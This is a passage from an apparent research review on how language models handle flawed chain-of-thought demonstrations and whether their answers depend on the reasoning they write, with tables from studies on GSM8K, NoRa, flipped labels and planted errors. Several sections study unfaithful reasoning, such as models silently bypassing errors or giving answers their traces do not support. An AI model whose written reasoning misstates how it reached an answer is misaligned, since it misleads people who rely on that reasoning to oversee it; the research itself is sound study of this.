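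The coin-flip task avoids this problem because it has only two possible answers. If the other demonstrations reverse the answer as the published example does, the test is effectively a flipped-label test with reasoning added, and a model that followed the demonstrations would score close to zero. None of the four models scored that low. The lowest score was text-davinci-001's 52%, which looks like guessing, and the reversal had no effect on text-davinci-002.

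The model text-davinci-002 followed demonstrations that labelled praise "negative" but not ones in which an unflipped coin turned over. The prompts differed in many ways, so any explanation is partly a guess. One possibility is that a label is a convention, which a model can change without interpreting the review differently, but how a coin behaves is not a matter of convention. The written steps may also have kept the answer right. The model correctly wrote that the coin was heads up and that Sal then flipped it, and "no" followed from those steps.

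In both GSM8K and the coin-flip task, the experimenters edited only the demonstrations. Text-davinci-002 mostly wrote sound traces of its own before answering, even when given Wang et al.'s invalid rationales, so its high score doesn't show whether it would have answered correctly after a bad trace.

The results also provide little evidence about model size. Wei et al. made a claim about how large and small models differ, but these studies used only large ones because small models gained little from rationales. The smallest model with a published size was the 62-billion-parameter PaLM, which Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh chose because it was the smallest PaLM model that benefited clearly on a range of tasks. Flan-PaLM was immune because of its training, and PaLM and text-davinci-002 differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of size.

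Sound reasoning after invalid demonstrations is also not clearly a success. Wang and colleagues point out that the prompt could be read as asking for invalid steps on the new question, in which case the model failed to grasp the task. Eight unrelated errors specify any task poorly. But the point matters for teaching a model an unfamiliar method through examples, because a model that replaces the bad reasoning in demonstrations with its usual reasoning might do the same with good but unusual reasoning. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend testing models on problems about which the models have less prior knowledge and would have to take the method from the prompt.

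## When do wrong demonstrations change the reasoning of newer models?

In tests from 2022 and 2023, invalid rationales did limited harm, but most of those tests used arithmetic and facts that the models had learned in training, with three to eight demonstrations per prompt. Researchers have since tried less familiar problems, as Wang, Min and colleagues recommended, and some have used far more demonstrations. Wrong demonstrations did much more harm in both cases.

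### Errors in an unfamiliar method

*Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (Zhou, Tao and colleagues, 2024) introduces NoRa, a set of 26,391 questions. One of its tasks is addition in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8. Three demonstrations show how to add two digits in base 10, divide by 9, write down the remainder and carry the quotient. In other tasks, the model translates commands such as "turn around right" into a sequence of moves, or works out family relations, such as who an aunt's sister's mother is.

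Zhou and colleagues kept the questions, the answers and all the correct steps, and inserted extra steps between the correct ones. Some were true but irrelevant, such as the names of the Earth's five oceans in the middle of a base-9 sum. Others were inaccurate, such as 5 + 9 = 14. "Inaccurate" is slightly loose here, because 5 + 9 = 14 is true in ordinary arithmetic, but the sum plays no part in the method and base 9 has no digit 9.

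The table shows the percent accuracy of GPT-3.5, averaged over three amounts of noise.

| Task | No demonstrations | Sound rationales | Irrelevant steps added | Inaccurate steps added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-9 addition | 7.2 | 46.4 | 32.1 | 13.1 |
| Base-11 addition | 5.5 | 23.9 | 14.5 | 8.1 |
| Commands, same length as in the demonstrations | 8.8 | 32.7 | 25.4 | 26.0 |
| Commands, longer than in the demonstrations | 0.0 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
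| Family relations | 40.0 | 45.7 | 42.7 | 32.8 |

In base 9, the inaccurate steps left only 15% of the demonstrations' benefit, or (13.1 − 7.2) / (46.4 − 7.2). On GSM8K, text-davinci-002 had kept 73% of the benefit with invalid rationales. When Zhou and colleagues added six inaccurate steps to rationales that originally had eight, accuracy fell to 6.0%, slightly lower than with no demonstrations. The randomness they used in sampling the model's words doesn't explain the result, because when the model always chose the most probable word, accuracy was 61.0% with sound rationales and 5.0% with the noisiest ones.

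As Wang, Min and colleagues anticipated, the likely explanation is that GPT-3.5 could solve few base-9 problems unaided, so it had no good method of its own to use instead of the one in the prompt. But the other tasks don't follow this pattern closely. The model also needed the demonstrations to translate commands, yet with inaccurate steps it kept 72% of the benefit on commands of the same length. Perhaps a stray translation of some other command is easier to ignore than a stray sum, which is easily mistaken for part of the calculation. On family relations, the model did almost as well without demonstrations as with sound ones, yet demonstrations with inaccurate steps lowered its score to 7 points below its score with none.

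Attaching a sound rationale to the wrong question did much less harm. In base 9, giving each question the rationale and answer from another question lowered accuracy only from 46.4% to 45.5%. Moving only the rationales, so that they matched neither the question nor the answer, lowered it to 34.5%. A model can evidently still learn the method from a correct base-9 calculation that belongs to a different question.

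Zhou and colleagues tested three other models with a moderate amount of noise. In base 9, Gemini-Pro scored 12.7% without demonstrations and 88.0% with sound ones, but inaccurate steps lowered its score by 66.8 points. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters lost at most 2.2 points on any task. On base 9, this small loss is not good evidence of robustness, because the model scored only 4.9% even with sound demonstrations.

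### From four demonstrations to forty

Adding demonstrations gives a model more examples of the method but also more errors, and NoRa shows that either effect can outweigh the other. When each base-9 rationale contained two inaccurate steps, going from one demonstration to five raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 17.5% to 25.6%. When each contained six, the same increase in demonstrations lowered accuracy from 11.3% to 5.7%.

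Yang and colleagues tested open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on prompts with up to 40 demonstrations. They had GPT-4 write the demonstrations for each task, then made either the answers or the rationales false. In a task about dates, for example, they replaced the answer with a random date or shifted the dates in the rationale by 30 days. With four or five demonstrations, neither edit made much difference, as in the earlier studies. With 40, each edit cut accuracy roughly in half on both the date task and GSM8K. The earlier studies may therefore have found little harm partly because they used few demonstrations.

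The false rationales swapped the arithmetic operators but kept the results, so Leah's first step would become 32 − 42 = 74. A model that read the minus sign as "add" would still get every answer right. The drop on GSM8K therefore reflects more than models copying the error. It suggests that the swapped signs disrupted the calculation rather than that the models learned a consistent rule from them.

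Yang and colleagues also gave models GSM8K problems after demonstrations from other tasks, such as coin flips or questions about sports, which helps separate the effect of a wrong step from that of an unrelated topic. The models still did arithmetic, but they used more connecting words such as "so" and "therefore", as the demonstrations did. Some of these prompts worked nearly as well as demonstrations from GSM8K, and much better than telling the model to think step by step. In 2022, irrelevant rationales had made text-davinci-002 drift off topic, but those rationales did not match their own questions, whereas each demonstration here was sound and only its topic was unrelated to the problem.

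### Why two answers make flipping easier

Models reversed their answers most clearly on the coin-flip task. Yang and colleagues swapped "yes" and "no" in the demonstrations' answers but left the rationales correct. As they added demonstrations, accuracy fell faster than on the other tasks, and even an 8-billion-parameter model began to give reversed answers.

The task had only two possible answers, so all 40 demonstrations fit one rule, which was to work out the correct answer and then give the other one. On GSM8K, the false answers were random numbers, so no rule could determine the next one.

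Suppose, for example, that the demonstrations lead a model to put 90% of its probability on the false pattern and 10% on the usual one. Yang and colleagues always took the most probable next word, so in the coin-flip task the model would give the reversed answer every time. On a number problem, if the 90% is spread evenly over 100 possible answers, each gets 0.9%. The right number also gets the 10% from the usual pattern, for a total of 10.9%, so the model would still choose it. This would explain why accuracy fell more gradually on GSM8K, but not why it eventually halved.

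Yang and colleagues contrast the coin-flip result with Wei et al.'s finding that small models cannot flip labels. The coin-flip result is evidence against a general limit on small models, as are some of the later tests without reasoning. But the conditions differ, since Wei et al. used no rationales and at most 32 demonstrations on two-label tasks. The rationales in the coin-flip demonstrations were sound, so a model that imitated them perfectly would track the coin correctly and then write the opposite answer. The result therefore doesn't show that the 8-billion-parameter model learned to reason badly.

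Yang and colleagues made the rationales in coin-flip demonstrations false by changing "flipped" to "not flipped" and "is" to "not is" throughout, but kept the answers correct. Accuracy hardly changed. They suggest that having so few possible answers helped the model associate patterns in the text with the right ones. But a model that copied the negated wording could still end on the right answer, as the demonstrations did. Stable accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the model copied the false steps or disregarded them.

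### Marking a wrong rationale as wrong

In all these experiments, the prompt contained no warning about the errors. Chia, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one in *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. Each of their four demonstrations gave a correct explanation, then one headed "Wrong Explanation". In one example, James writes a 3-page letter to two friends twice a week, which comes to 624 pages a year. The wrong explanation uses the same equations in a scrambled order and ends with 12 pages a year.

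Showing GPT-3.5 a wrong rationale under a clear heading, beside a correct version, raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 69.2% to 79.0%, and on the factual questions in Bamboogle from 40.8% to 56.8%. All five kinds of wrong rationale that Chia and colleagues tried helped. Rationales with invalid logic helped least, with 76.0% on GSM8K, while scrambled or irrelevant ones gave between 78.8% and 80.2%. Irrelevant rationales, which were so harmful when unmarked, did no harm in this format.

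It is less certain that the warning itself caused the improvement. The contrastive prompts were mainly compared with prompts that had only the correct explanation, which were shorter and went through each problem only once. On two simpler sets of word problems, ordinary chain-of-thought demonstrations scored lower than demonstrations with no reasoning, which suggests the baseline prompts were not very good. A fairer test would put the same wrong rationales in the same place without the word "wrong".

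Zhou and colleagues later tried the contrastive method on NoRa, giving GPT-3.5 a clean demonstration alongside noisy ones that contained inaccurate steps. The model averaged 33.2% on base-9 problems, compared with 13.1% for ordinary prompting and 46.4% when the demonstrations had sound rationales. Asking it to review its own answer, without a clean demonstration, gave only 14.8%.

Their own method worked better, raising accuracy on the same problems to 53.7%. It shows the model one clean demonstration and asks it to rewrite each noisy one to match. The model then solves the new problem several times, and the final answer is chosen by vote. Some of the gain comes from the voting, since the method also raised accuracy with sound rationales, to 60.7%. But the result suggests that GPT-3.5 could repair most of the errors when it had a correct example to compare them with, and that it didn't do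 so unprompted.

### Larger models and damaged demonstrations

In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) replaced half or all of the words in demonstrations with "XXX", or shuffled the words, and tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters. Accuracy on GSM8K and on harder competition problems mostly changed little, and the largest model was the least affected. With half the words replaced, it sometimes did slightly better than with intact demonstrations.

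The "XXX" demonstrations left out information but did not contradict anything, so a 72-billion-parameter model that coped with them might still copy a false step. The models also had little need of the demonstrations, since they generally did as well or better with only an instruction to reason step by step and put the answer in a box. Earlier evaluations missed this because the scoring program took the last number in the output as the answer, which was not always the boxed one. Demonstrations raised those scores by teaching the expected format. Once Cheng and colleagues fixed the scoring, only weaker or older models, such as Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, clearly gained from demonstrations.

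Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models tend to ignore the demonstrations, and point out that little of the models' attention goes to them. But their error counts suggest that intact demonstrations, at least, do affect the answers. On GSM8K's 1,319 problems, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters made 183 errors without demonstrations and 182 with eight, but only 91 of those errors were on the same problems. Adding the demonstrations therefore changed the outcome on 183 problems, correcting 92 errors and introducing 91. Even an unimportant change to a prompt can alter some answers, so this doesn't show that the model learned anything from the demonstrations.

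In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and also found that the largest ones were often stable, but all of their demonstrations were correct. In a logical reasoning task with eight demonstrations, they added distracting facts to the demonstrations' questions and shuffled the premises without changing the rationales or answers. For example, a question about whether Alice is a famous musician might also mention that Bob is one.

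On the hardest logic problems, editing all eight demonstrations lowered the score of Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters from 87.1% to 86.6%, and that of Gemma 4 with 31 billion from 85.9% to 84.6%. These results show that the two models can learn from examples with cluttered questions. The reasoning in the examples was still valid, so the results don't show whether the models would resist false reasoning. In the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, the larger model lost less, but by different amounts. Llama 3.1 lost 5.9 points at 8 billion parameters and 5.3 at 70 billion, while Qwen2.5 lost 6.9 at 14 billion and 3.7 at 72 billion.

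The film-review test is more revealing, although it involved no written reasoning. Qiu and colleagues changed sentences such as "I can say … that this film is wonderful" to begin "I can't say", and changed the label from "positive" to "negative" to match. The new label is correct, but for a model that attended to "wonderful" and missed "can't", it would be much like a flipped label. The table shows accuracy in percent with 32 demonstrations, either all original or all edited.

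| Model | Original reviews, original demonstrations | Original reviews, edited demonstrations | Edited reviews, original demonstrations | Edited reviews, edited demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0 | 56.9 | 48.0 | 88.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 100.0 | 87.6 | 45.3 | 74.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.9 | 66.0 | 62.6 | 85.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 80.8 | 95.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 96.8 | 92.1 | 47.5 | 71.7 |
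| Qwen2.5 32B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 37.3 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100.0 | 92.1 | 39.2 | 15.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100.0 | 99.4 | 96.7 | 99.8 |

Llama 2 7B got about half of the edited reviews wrong when given unedited demonstrations. When given edited ones, it got many unedited reviews wrong, as if it had learned that praise means "negative". It could classify both kinds, since it scored above 93% on each with no demonstrations. Edited demonstrations raised Qwen2.5 32B's score on edited reviews from 79.1% to 99.2%, and it still got every unedited review right, so it seems to have learned when the new pattern applied.

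Size doesn't fully explain these results either. In the Llama 2 family, the 13-billion-parameter model kept 97.3% on ordinary reviews after seeing edited demonstrations, more than the 70-billion-parameter model did. Qwen3.5 2B did worse on edited reviews as it saw more edited demonstrations, which neither copying nor understanding would readily explain.

### Reasoning models

Qiu and colleagues turned off the long reasoning mode of the Qwen3.5 models wherever they could, so their results are only weak evidence about models that reason at length before answering. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, tested such models with up to 32 billion parameters, using Qwen3 models and versions of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. For each question, they retrieved the most similar problems from a collection of 114,000 and put DeepSeek-R1's solutions to them in the prompt. These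 high-quality demonstrations should, if anything, have helped.

Every model did worse with the demonstrations, and more demonstrations made the losses larger. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one demonstration lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16% and three by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, one lowered it by 1 to 5% and three by 4 to 8%. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so if these are percentage points, a drop of 6 is about two problems. The consistent decline across models and benchmarks is stronger evidence than any single figure.

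Wang, Liang and colleagues attribute much of the harm to copying between problems that look alike. In their example, the demonstration and the new question both use the digits 1 to 8. The demonstration makes two four-digit numbers as close as possible by splitting the digits into groups that each sum to about 18, while the new question is about divisibility by 22. The model carried the idea over and concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each sum to 18, which Wang, Liang and colleagues present as a misapplied shortcut.

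But that conclusion is correct if the number uses each digit once. The digits sum to 36, and for the number to be divisible by 11, the sums of the digits in alternating positions must differ by a multiple of 11. Two whole numbers that sum to 36 differ by an even amount, so the difference is 0 or 22. A difference of 22 would need sums of 29 and 7, but four different digits can't sum to less than 10, so both sums must be 18. The model may have copied this conclusion instead of proving it, and it still had to make the last digit even, but the example doesn't show the model carrying over a false conclusion from the demonstration.

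Their second example is better evidence. The demonstration forbids choosing any two neighbours and lists all the neighbouring pairs. The new question is about choosing chairs in a row so that no chosen chair has chosen chairs on both sides, which would allow chairs 1, 2 and 4. The model instead applied the rule that no two chosen chairs may be adjacent, which rules out that selection. Wang, Liang and colleagues classify this as a failure to transfer the demonstration's useful method of listing neighbours, but the model also seems to have used the demonstration's constraint instead of the question's.

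Copying may not account for the whole loss. DeepSeek-R1's solutions are long, so comparing prompts with and without them can't separate the effect of their content from that of their length. Another experiment gives some evidence of where the harm occurs. Wang, Liang and colleagues let the model write its reasoning trace with a demonstration in the prompt, then removed the demonstration before it answered. Accuracy was higher than when the demonstration stayed in the prompt, but still lower than without demonstrations. In the earlier notation, they removed X from the second factor, P(a | X, q, r), so the remaining loss must have come through the trace.

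Most scores improved when Yang and colleagues gave ordinary models long solutions written by reasoning models as demonstrations. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 27% to as much as 46% on GSM8K. The instruction-tuned version, which started at 77%, rose to 82% with one set of long demonstrations and fell to 62% with another. Weaker models had more to gain from an example of careful working, as Cheng and colleagues also found with ordinary demonstrations.

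### Can the two findings about size both be true?

Larger models followed flipped labels more in Wei et al.'s experiments, but were less affected by damaged demonstrations in several later ones. Both findings could hold if larger models follow demonstrations more when only the demonstrations define the task, and less when the models can already solve it.

Much of the evidence fits this idea. A model can learn only from the prompt that "foo" means a negative review, and larger models were better at learning such labels. Blanking out the demonstrations barely affected Qwen2.5 72B on school mathematics problems, which it could already solve. The film-review results for Qwen2.5 32B fit both halves of the idea, since the same demonstrations changed the model's answers only where it needed them.

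The flipped-label results are hard to reconcile with this account. Text-davinci-002 could already classify about 90% of the test items correctly, so it should have disregarded the wrong labels, but it followed most of them. The account can hold only if "the task" means which answer the prompt requires, not how to work it out. Reversed labels change only the required answer, while a false sum interferes with the method, and a capable model already has its own. Yang and colleagues' coin-flip results are consistent with this distinction, because the 8-billion-parameter model adopted reversed answers but kept its accuracy when only the rationales were false.

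Even the revised account leaves several results unexplained. Models that could solve many GSM8K problems still lost about half their accuracy after 40 false demonstrations, so enough contrary evidence can mislead a model even on a task it can do. GPT-3.5 reached most of its best accuracy on family relations without help, yet inaccurate steps still hurt it. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model got worse with sound demonstrations that it didn't need. These models can't reliably solve AIME problems, which may make them easier to mislead there, but under the revised account they should still use demonstrations only where they help.

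Differences that seem to come from model size may come from how much a model gains from demonstrations. A model that gains little may have less to lose when they are wrong, whatever its size. On NoRa's base-9 problems, Gemini-Pro gained 75 points from sound demonstrations and lost 67 when they contained errors, while Llama 2 70B gained 3 and lost no more than about 2. The loss can still exceed the gain, as when GPT-3.5 gained only 6 points from sound demonstrations on family relations and lost 13 when they contained inaccurate steps. The largest models in the GSM8K tests had little to gain, so their stability is weak evidence that size itself makes a model resistant.

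A better test would give models of several sizes from one family demonstrations of an invented calculation method, which they could not have learned in training, with the same error in every rationale. If the reconciliation is right, the larger models should reproduce the error more often, because the prompt would be their only source for the method. If they corrected the error, knowledge of the task would not be enough to explain why larger models are less likely to follow faulty rationales.

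## Does the answer depend on the reasoning the model writes?

To test whether a model's answer depends on the reasoning it writes, researchers edit that reasoning and keep the prompt and question the same. Experiments with edited demonstrations don't settle this, because they change the prompt, which can affect either the reasoning or the answer.

### Four ways to edit a trace

Lanham and colleagues developed the usual tests on an assistant model with 175 billion parameters. The model answered multiple-choice questions from eight benchmarks, ranging from algebra problems (AQuA) to easy school science (ARC Easy). For each question it wrote 100 reasoning traces, averaging four sentences, and after each one the researchers asked for the single most likely answer. They then changed the traces in four ways.

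First, they cut each trace short after every sentence in turn. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after four, the last three made no difference to the answer. Second, they planted a mistake and let the model continue, as in the question about televisions. Third, they replaced the trace with rows of dots to test whether the model benefits just from having more text to process before it answers. Fourth, they had a language model that had not seen the question reword the start of the trace, to test whether the benefit came from information hidden in the wording.

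The dots didn't improve accuracy, and on some tasks they slightly lowered it. Rewording the reasoning made almost no difference. The benefit of reasoning therefore seems to come from what the sentences mean, at least in this model.

For the first two tests, Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the answer stayed the same against how much of the trace came before the cut or the mistake. They summarised each plot by the area over the curve (AOC):

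AOC = Σₙ wₙ ∫₀¹ [1 − sₙ(x)] dx

Here x is the share of the trace that comes before the edit, sₙ(x) is the share of answers that stay the same in traces of n sentences, and wₙ is the share of traces that have n sentences. If half of the answers changed regardless of where the mistake appeared, the AOC would be 0.5. A higher AOC means the answers rely more on the trace.

| Task | AOC, trace cut short | AOC, mistake planted | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
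|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
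| ARC Easy (science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Mistakes planted in the model's reasoning changed roughly half of the answers on AQuA and 7% on ARC Easy. These figures are approximate. The model that wrote the mistakes produced a plausible one at least 80% of the time, so some of the edits may have been harmless. But the test also had the model being tested rewrite the rest of its reasoning with some randomness, which would change a few answers even without a mistake. This randomness matters most on AQuA, where the model was already often wrong.

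Accuracy without a trace predicts how much the model relied on its reasoning much better than the accuracy gain from reasoning does. The AOC falls almost steadily from the hardest task to the easiest. The gain is a poor predictor because on LogiQA, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, yet the AOC was the second highest. Lanham and colleagues suggest that the model relies on its trace when it can't do the task without one.

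### The form of the reasoning

How much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning also varies with how that reasoning is laid out. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared three layouts on 1,200 questions from four tasks, using one model with the same base model as Claude 1.3.

In ordinary chain of thought, the model reasons in prose. In chain-of-thought decomposition, it breaks the question into smaller ones and answers them in turn. For example, to decide whether The Shins formed before Paramore, it asks when each band formed and answers 1996 and 2004. In factored decomposition, the model answers each smaller question in a separate prompt that doesn't contain the original question, then uses the collected answers to answer the original one.

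| Layout | Accuracy | Answers changed by a planted mistake | Sensitivity to cutting the trace short (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 10.8 |
| Chain-of-thought decomposition | 85.6% | 28.7% | 11.7 |
| Factored decomposition | 81.8% | 33.6% | 20.5 |

Chain-of-thought decomposition tripled the effect of a mistake and lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, so the 9.6% figure is not fixed by the model or the tasks. Part of the difference may come from the mistakes themselves. Changing 1996 to 2006 reverses the answer about the bands, but prose often includes sentences that the answer doesn't need, and a mistake in one of those may not change the answer.

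Cutting the trace short had about the same effect in the first two layouts. The model could often reach the same answer without the later subquestions, but it still followed a wrong step when the trace contained one, so a model can use reasoning that it does not need.

### Do larger models rely less on their reasoning?

Lanham and colleagues expected larger models to rely less on their written reasoning, because a more capable model is more likely to be able to answer without it. They tested models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters. To save computation, they measured how often each model gave the same answer with and without written reasoning, instead of running the full tests. In the 175-billion-parameter model, this measure had ranked the tasks in much the same order as the full tests.

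On seven of the eight tasks, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On six tasks, it also changed its answer more often than smaller models did. Those smaller models gained little or no accuracy from reasoning, and Lanham and colleagues suspect that they couldn't yet make use of it. From 13 billion parameters upwards, larger models' answers depended less on their own reasoning, whereas Wei et al. found that larger models followed flipped labels in the prompt more.

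A second experiment used sums of 2 to 16 numbers. Larger models more often gave the same answer with and without a reasoning trace, and answers also matched more often on easier sums.

If a model gives the same answer with and without its reasoning trace, it did not need the trace to reach that answer, but it may still have used it. Accuracy also limits how often the two answers can differ. On ARC Easy, the 175-billion-parameter model was right about 96% of the time both with and without reasoning. It was therefore right both times on at least about 96 + 96 − 100 = 92% of the questions, so its answer could have changed on at most about 8%. A model that was always right would never change its answer, so this comparison would make it appear not to rely on its trace even if it did.

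*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) investigated this link with accuracy in three families of open models. The Pythia models, which have 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, produced a curve like Lanham et al.'s, but with the turning point at 1 billion parameters. Many of the small models were guessing and tended to favour particular letters. A model that always answers "A" gives the same answer with and without reasoning, so it appears to ignore the reasoning.

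To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues divided the original measure by another one:

corrected score = U / N

U is the share of questions on which the model gives the same answer with and without a reasoning trace. N is the share on which, without a trace, it picks the same letter after the options are randomly shuffled. Correcting U for N made the Pythia curve much flatter, but in Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the corrected score still rose with size. The corrected score also correlated strongly with accuracy (R² = 0.74, compared with 0.025 for the uncorrected score). Bentham and colleagues take this correlation as a reason to doubt that the measure captures faithfulness.

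The correction probably creates part of that correlation. Suppose the questions have four options. A weak model that always answers "A" has a U of 1 and an N of 1, so its corrected score is 1. A strong model that answers 90% of questions correctly both times has a U of at least 0.9, but reshuffling leaves the right answer at the same letter only about a quarter of the time. If its N is 0.25, its corrected score is at least 3.6. N tends to fall as accuracy rises, so dividing by it gives accurate models higher scores even if they change their answers as often as other models do. The R² of 0.025 is also misleading, because R² measures how well a straight line fits, and the original score was high for both very weak and very strong models.

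The objection therefore applies mainly to the small models in Lanham et al.'s curve, and to the use of matching answers as a measure of faithfulness. It doesn't cast doubt on the decline among larger models, since Llama 2 showed it too. It also doesn't apply directly to the planted-mistake test, but Lanham et al. didn't run that test across model sizes.

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, compared several automatic measures with human judgments of which traces were unfaithful. Treating a trace as unfaithful whenever its answer was wrong worked at least as well as any purpose-built metric, scoring 0.696 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A language model prompted to act as a judge scored 0.782. About 69% of the traces that people judged unfaithful led to wrong answers, whereas Bentham et al.'s corrected score is highest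 for the models that are most often right. These results don't contradict each other, because one study compares answers and the other compares models, but the human judges and the corrected score probably aren't measuring the same thing.

### Planted errors across model sizes

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, provide some of the missing evidence about model size. They gave 13 models the first steps of solutions to GSM8K problems and had the models finish the solutions. They corrupted the steps in five ways, testing each on 100 problems, and compared the results with those for intact steps.

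| Corruption | Average loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| A false result in an equation | 18.0 |
| A switch of units, such as 10,800 seconds for 180 minutes | 8.6 |
| A false equation attributed to the problem's author | 2.8 |
| Missing steps | 2.2 |
| Irrelevant extra steps | 0.4 |

False equations hurt small models much more than large ones. The four models with published sizes of 8 billion parameters or fewer lost 29 to 58 points, with Ministral 3B falling from 80% to 22%. The four with published sizes above 100 billion lost 3 to 8 points. GPT 5.2 lost 7, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each scored one point higher with the error than without it.

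Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal also fitted a line through all 13 models, and on that line the share of accuracy a model keeps rises by 0.19 with each tenfold increase in size. That figure relies on guesses that several closed models have 500 billion to 2 trillion parameters. The difference between small and large models holds without the guesses, but no model of published size has between 8 and 109 billion parameters, so the results don't establish where the change happens.

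The models' continuations show how the errors led to wrong answers. Given the step 42 + 14 = 54, GPT-4o-mini halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. Gemini 3 Flash, however, called $40 − $7 = $89 a typo and continued with $33. The results for units are harder to interpret because some questions ask only how long something takes, so a correct time in seconds could count as wrong.

These partial solutions came from the dataset, so the models were continuing solutions they hadn't written. Gemini's remark about a typo suggests that it treated the steps as supplied text. The test therefore falls between editing the prompt and editing the model's own trace. GSM8K is also easy for the largest models, which can use the question to redo a wrong step. They may resist errors because they can do the problems easily, and size may matter only because it makes the problems easier.

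### The effect of difficulty

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, examined difficulty more directly, using the models' own traces. They kept only questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They changed one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. Lanham and colleagues had instead asked for the final answer in a new turn, which Jia and Mu argue lets the model solve the problem from scratch.

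In each continuation, the model ignored the error without comment (a "silent bypass"), pointed it out and corrected it, or followed it to a wrong answer. The table shows the model's accuracy on unedited questions and how often it followed the error.

| Model | GSM8K: accuracy, errors followed | MMLU: accuracy, errors followed | BIG-Bench Hard: accuracy, errors followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 86.5%, 3.9% | 74.8%, 22.3% | 57.9%, 40.9% |
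| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3%, 12.4% | 40.8%, 62.8% | 40.1%, 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 38.5%, 5.1% | 52.4%, 2.7% | 20.2%, 16.8% |

Gemma and Llama followed errors more often on the benchmarks that were harder for them. The two models are nearly the same size, but Llama was less accurate on all three benchmarks and followed more errors on each. This suggests that how hard a task is for a model matters more than how many parameters the model has.

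The kind of error could also explain the differences between benchmarks, because Jia and Mu changed numbers in GSM8K but used false statements in the other two. To check this, they tested Gemma with false statements in GSM8K traces, which led to wrong answers 6.5% of the time, still far below the rates on the other benchmarks. They also changed numbers in a hard arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard, which led to wrong answers 64.5% of the time.

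In Jia and Mu's statistical model, difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of error for only 0.8%. That last figure understates how much the kind of error can matter. On the same hard arithmetic task, changed numbers misled the language model 64.5% of the time, while false statements did so only 18.6% of the time.

The best evidence that difficulty matters comes from comparing subjects within MMLU, where the question format and the kinds of edit were the same. Gemma followed 7.5% of errors in high-school psychology and 53.7% in global facts. The BIG-Bench Hard figure is less reliable. The automatic labels gave 44%, but when two people checked a random sample by hand, the rate was 24%. The hand-checked rates were 15% on MMLU and zero on GSM8K, so the order of the benchmarks stayed the same.

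Llama 3.1 8B followed only 12.4% of the errors on GSM8K in Jia and Mu's test, but false equations lowered its accuracy by 35 points in *Fragile Thoughts*. Jia and Mu used only problems that the model had already solved, which probably made it easier for the model to recover. The tests also differed in how the steps were edited and who wrote them. How much a model appears to rely on its reasoning therefore depends heavily on the test.

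The distilled DeepSeek model, a small reasoning model, followed far fewer errors than Llama. Jia and Mu suggest that its training taught it to check its work. However, they edited the solution the model writes after its long reasoning, not the reasoning itself. If the original reasoning was still in the context, the model could have taken the answer from there. The results also come from a relatively small set of the model's longer solutions and don't follow the order of difficulty.

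Jia and Mu then trained a simple classifier on Gemma's internal activations around the edited step to predict whether the model would silently bypass the error. It was right 79.4% of the time, compared with 67.2% for always choosing the more common outcome. On a smaller set that people had labelled, it was right 66.7% of the time, compared with 60.6% for always guessing a bypass.

Adding a single vector to the activations made almost no difference to the outcome, and a combination of eight vectors changed it in only 14 of the 57 cases where the model had followed the error. The activations contain some information about what the model will do, but the experiment did not identify what causes that behavior.

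### When a model repairs the error

*Towards Better Chain-of-Thought* (2024) counts a trace as unfaithful if wrong reasoning leads to a right answer. This rule can misclassify traces with planted errors. A model that corrects the planted 64 in Leah's trace to 74 may then use the 74 to calculate its answer, 39. If an experimenter changed that 74 to 84, the model might answer 49. So the answer can depend on the trace even when the planted error doesn't change the answer.

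Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, took correct solutions that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B had written for word problems, changed numbers in them, and read the models' continuations by hand. They called a recovery faithful if the model identified the error, and unfaithful if it reached the right answer without mentioning the error.

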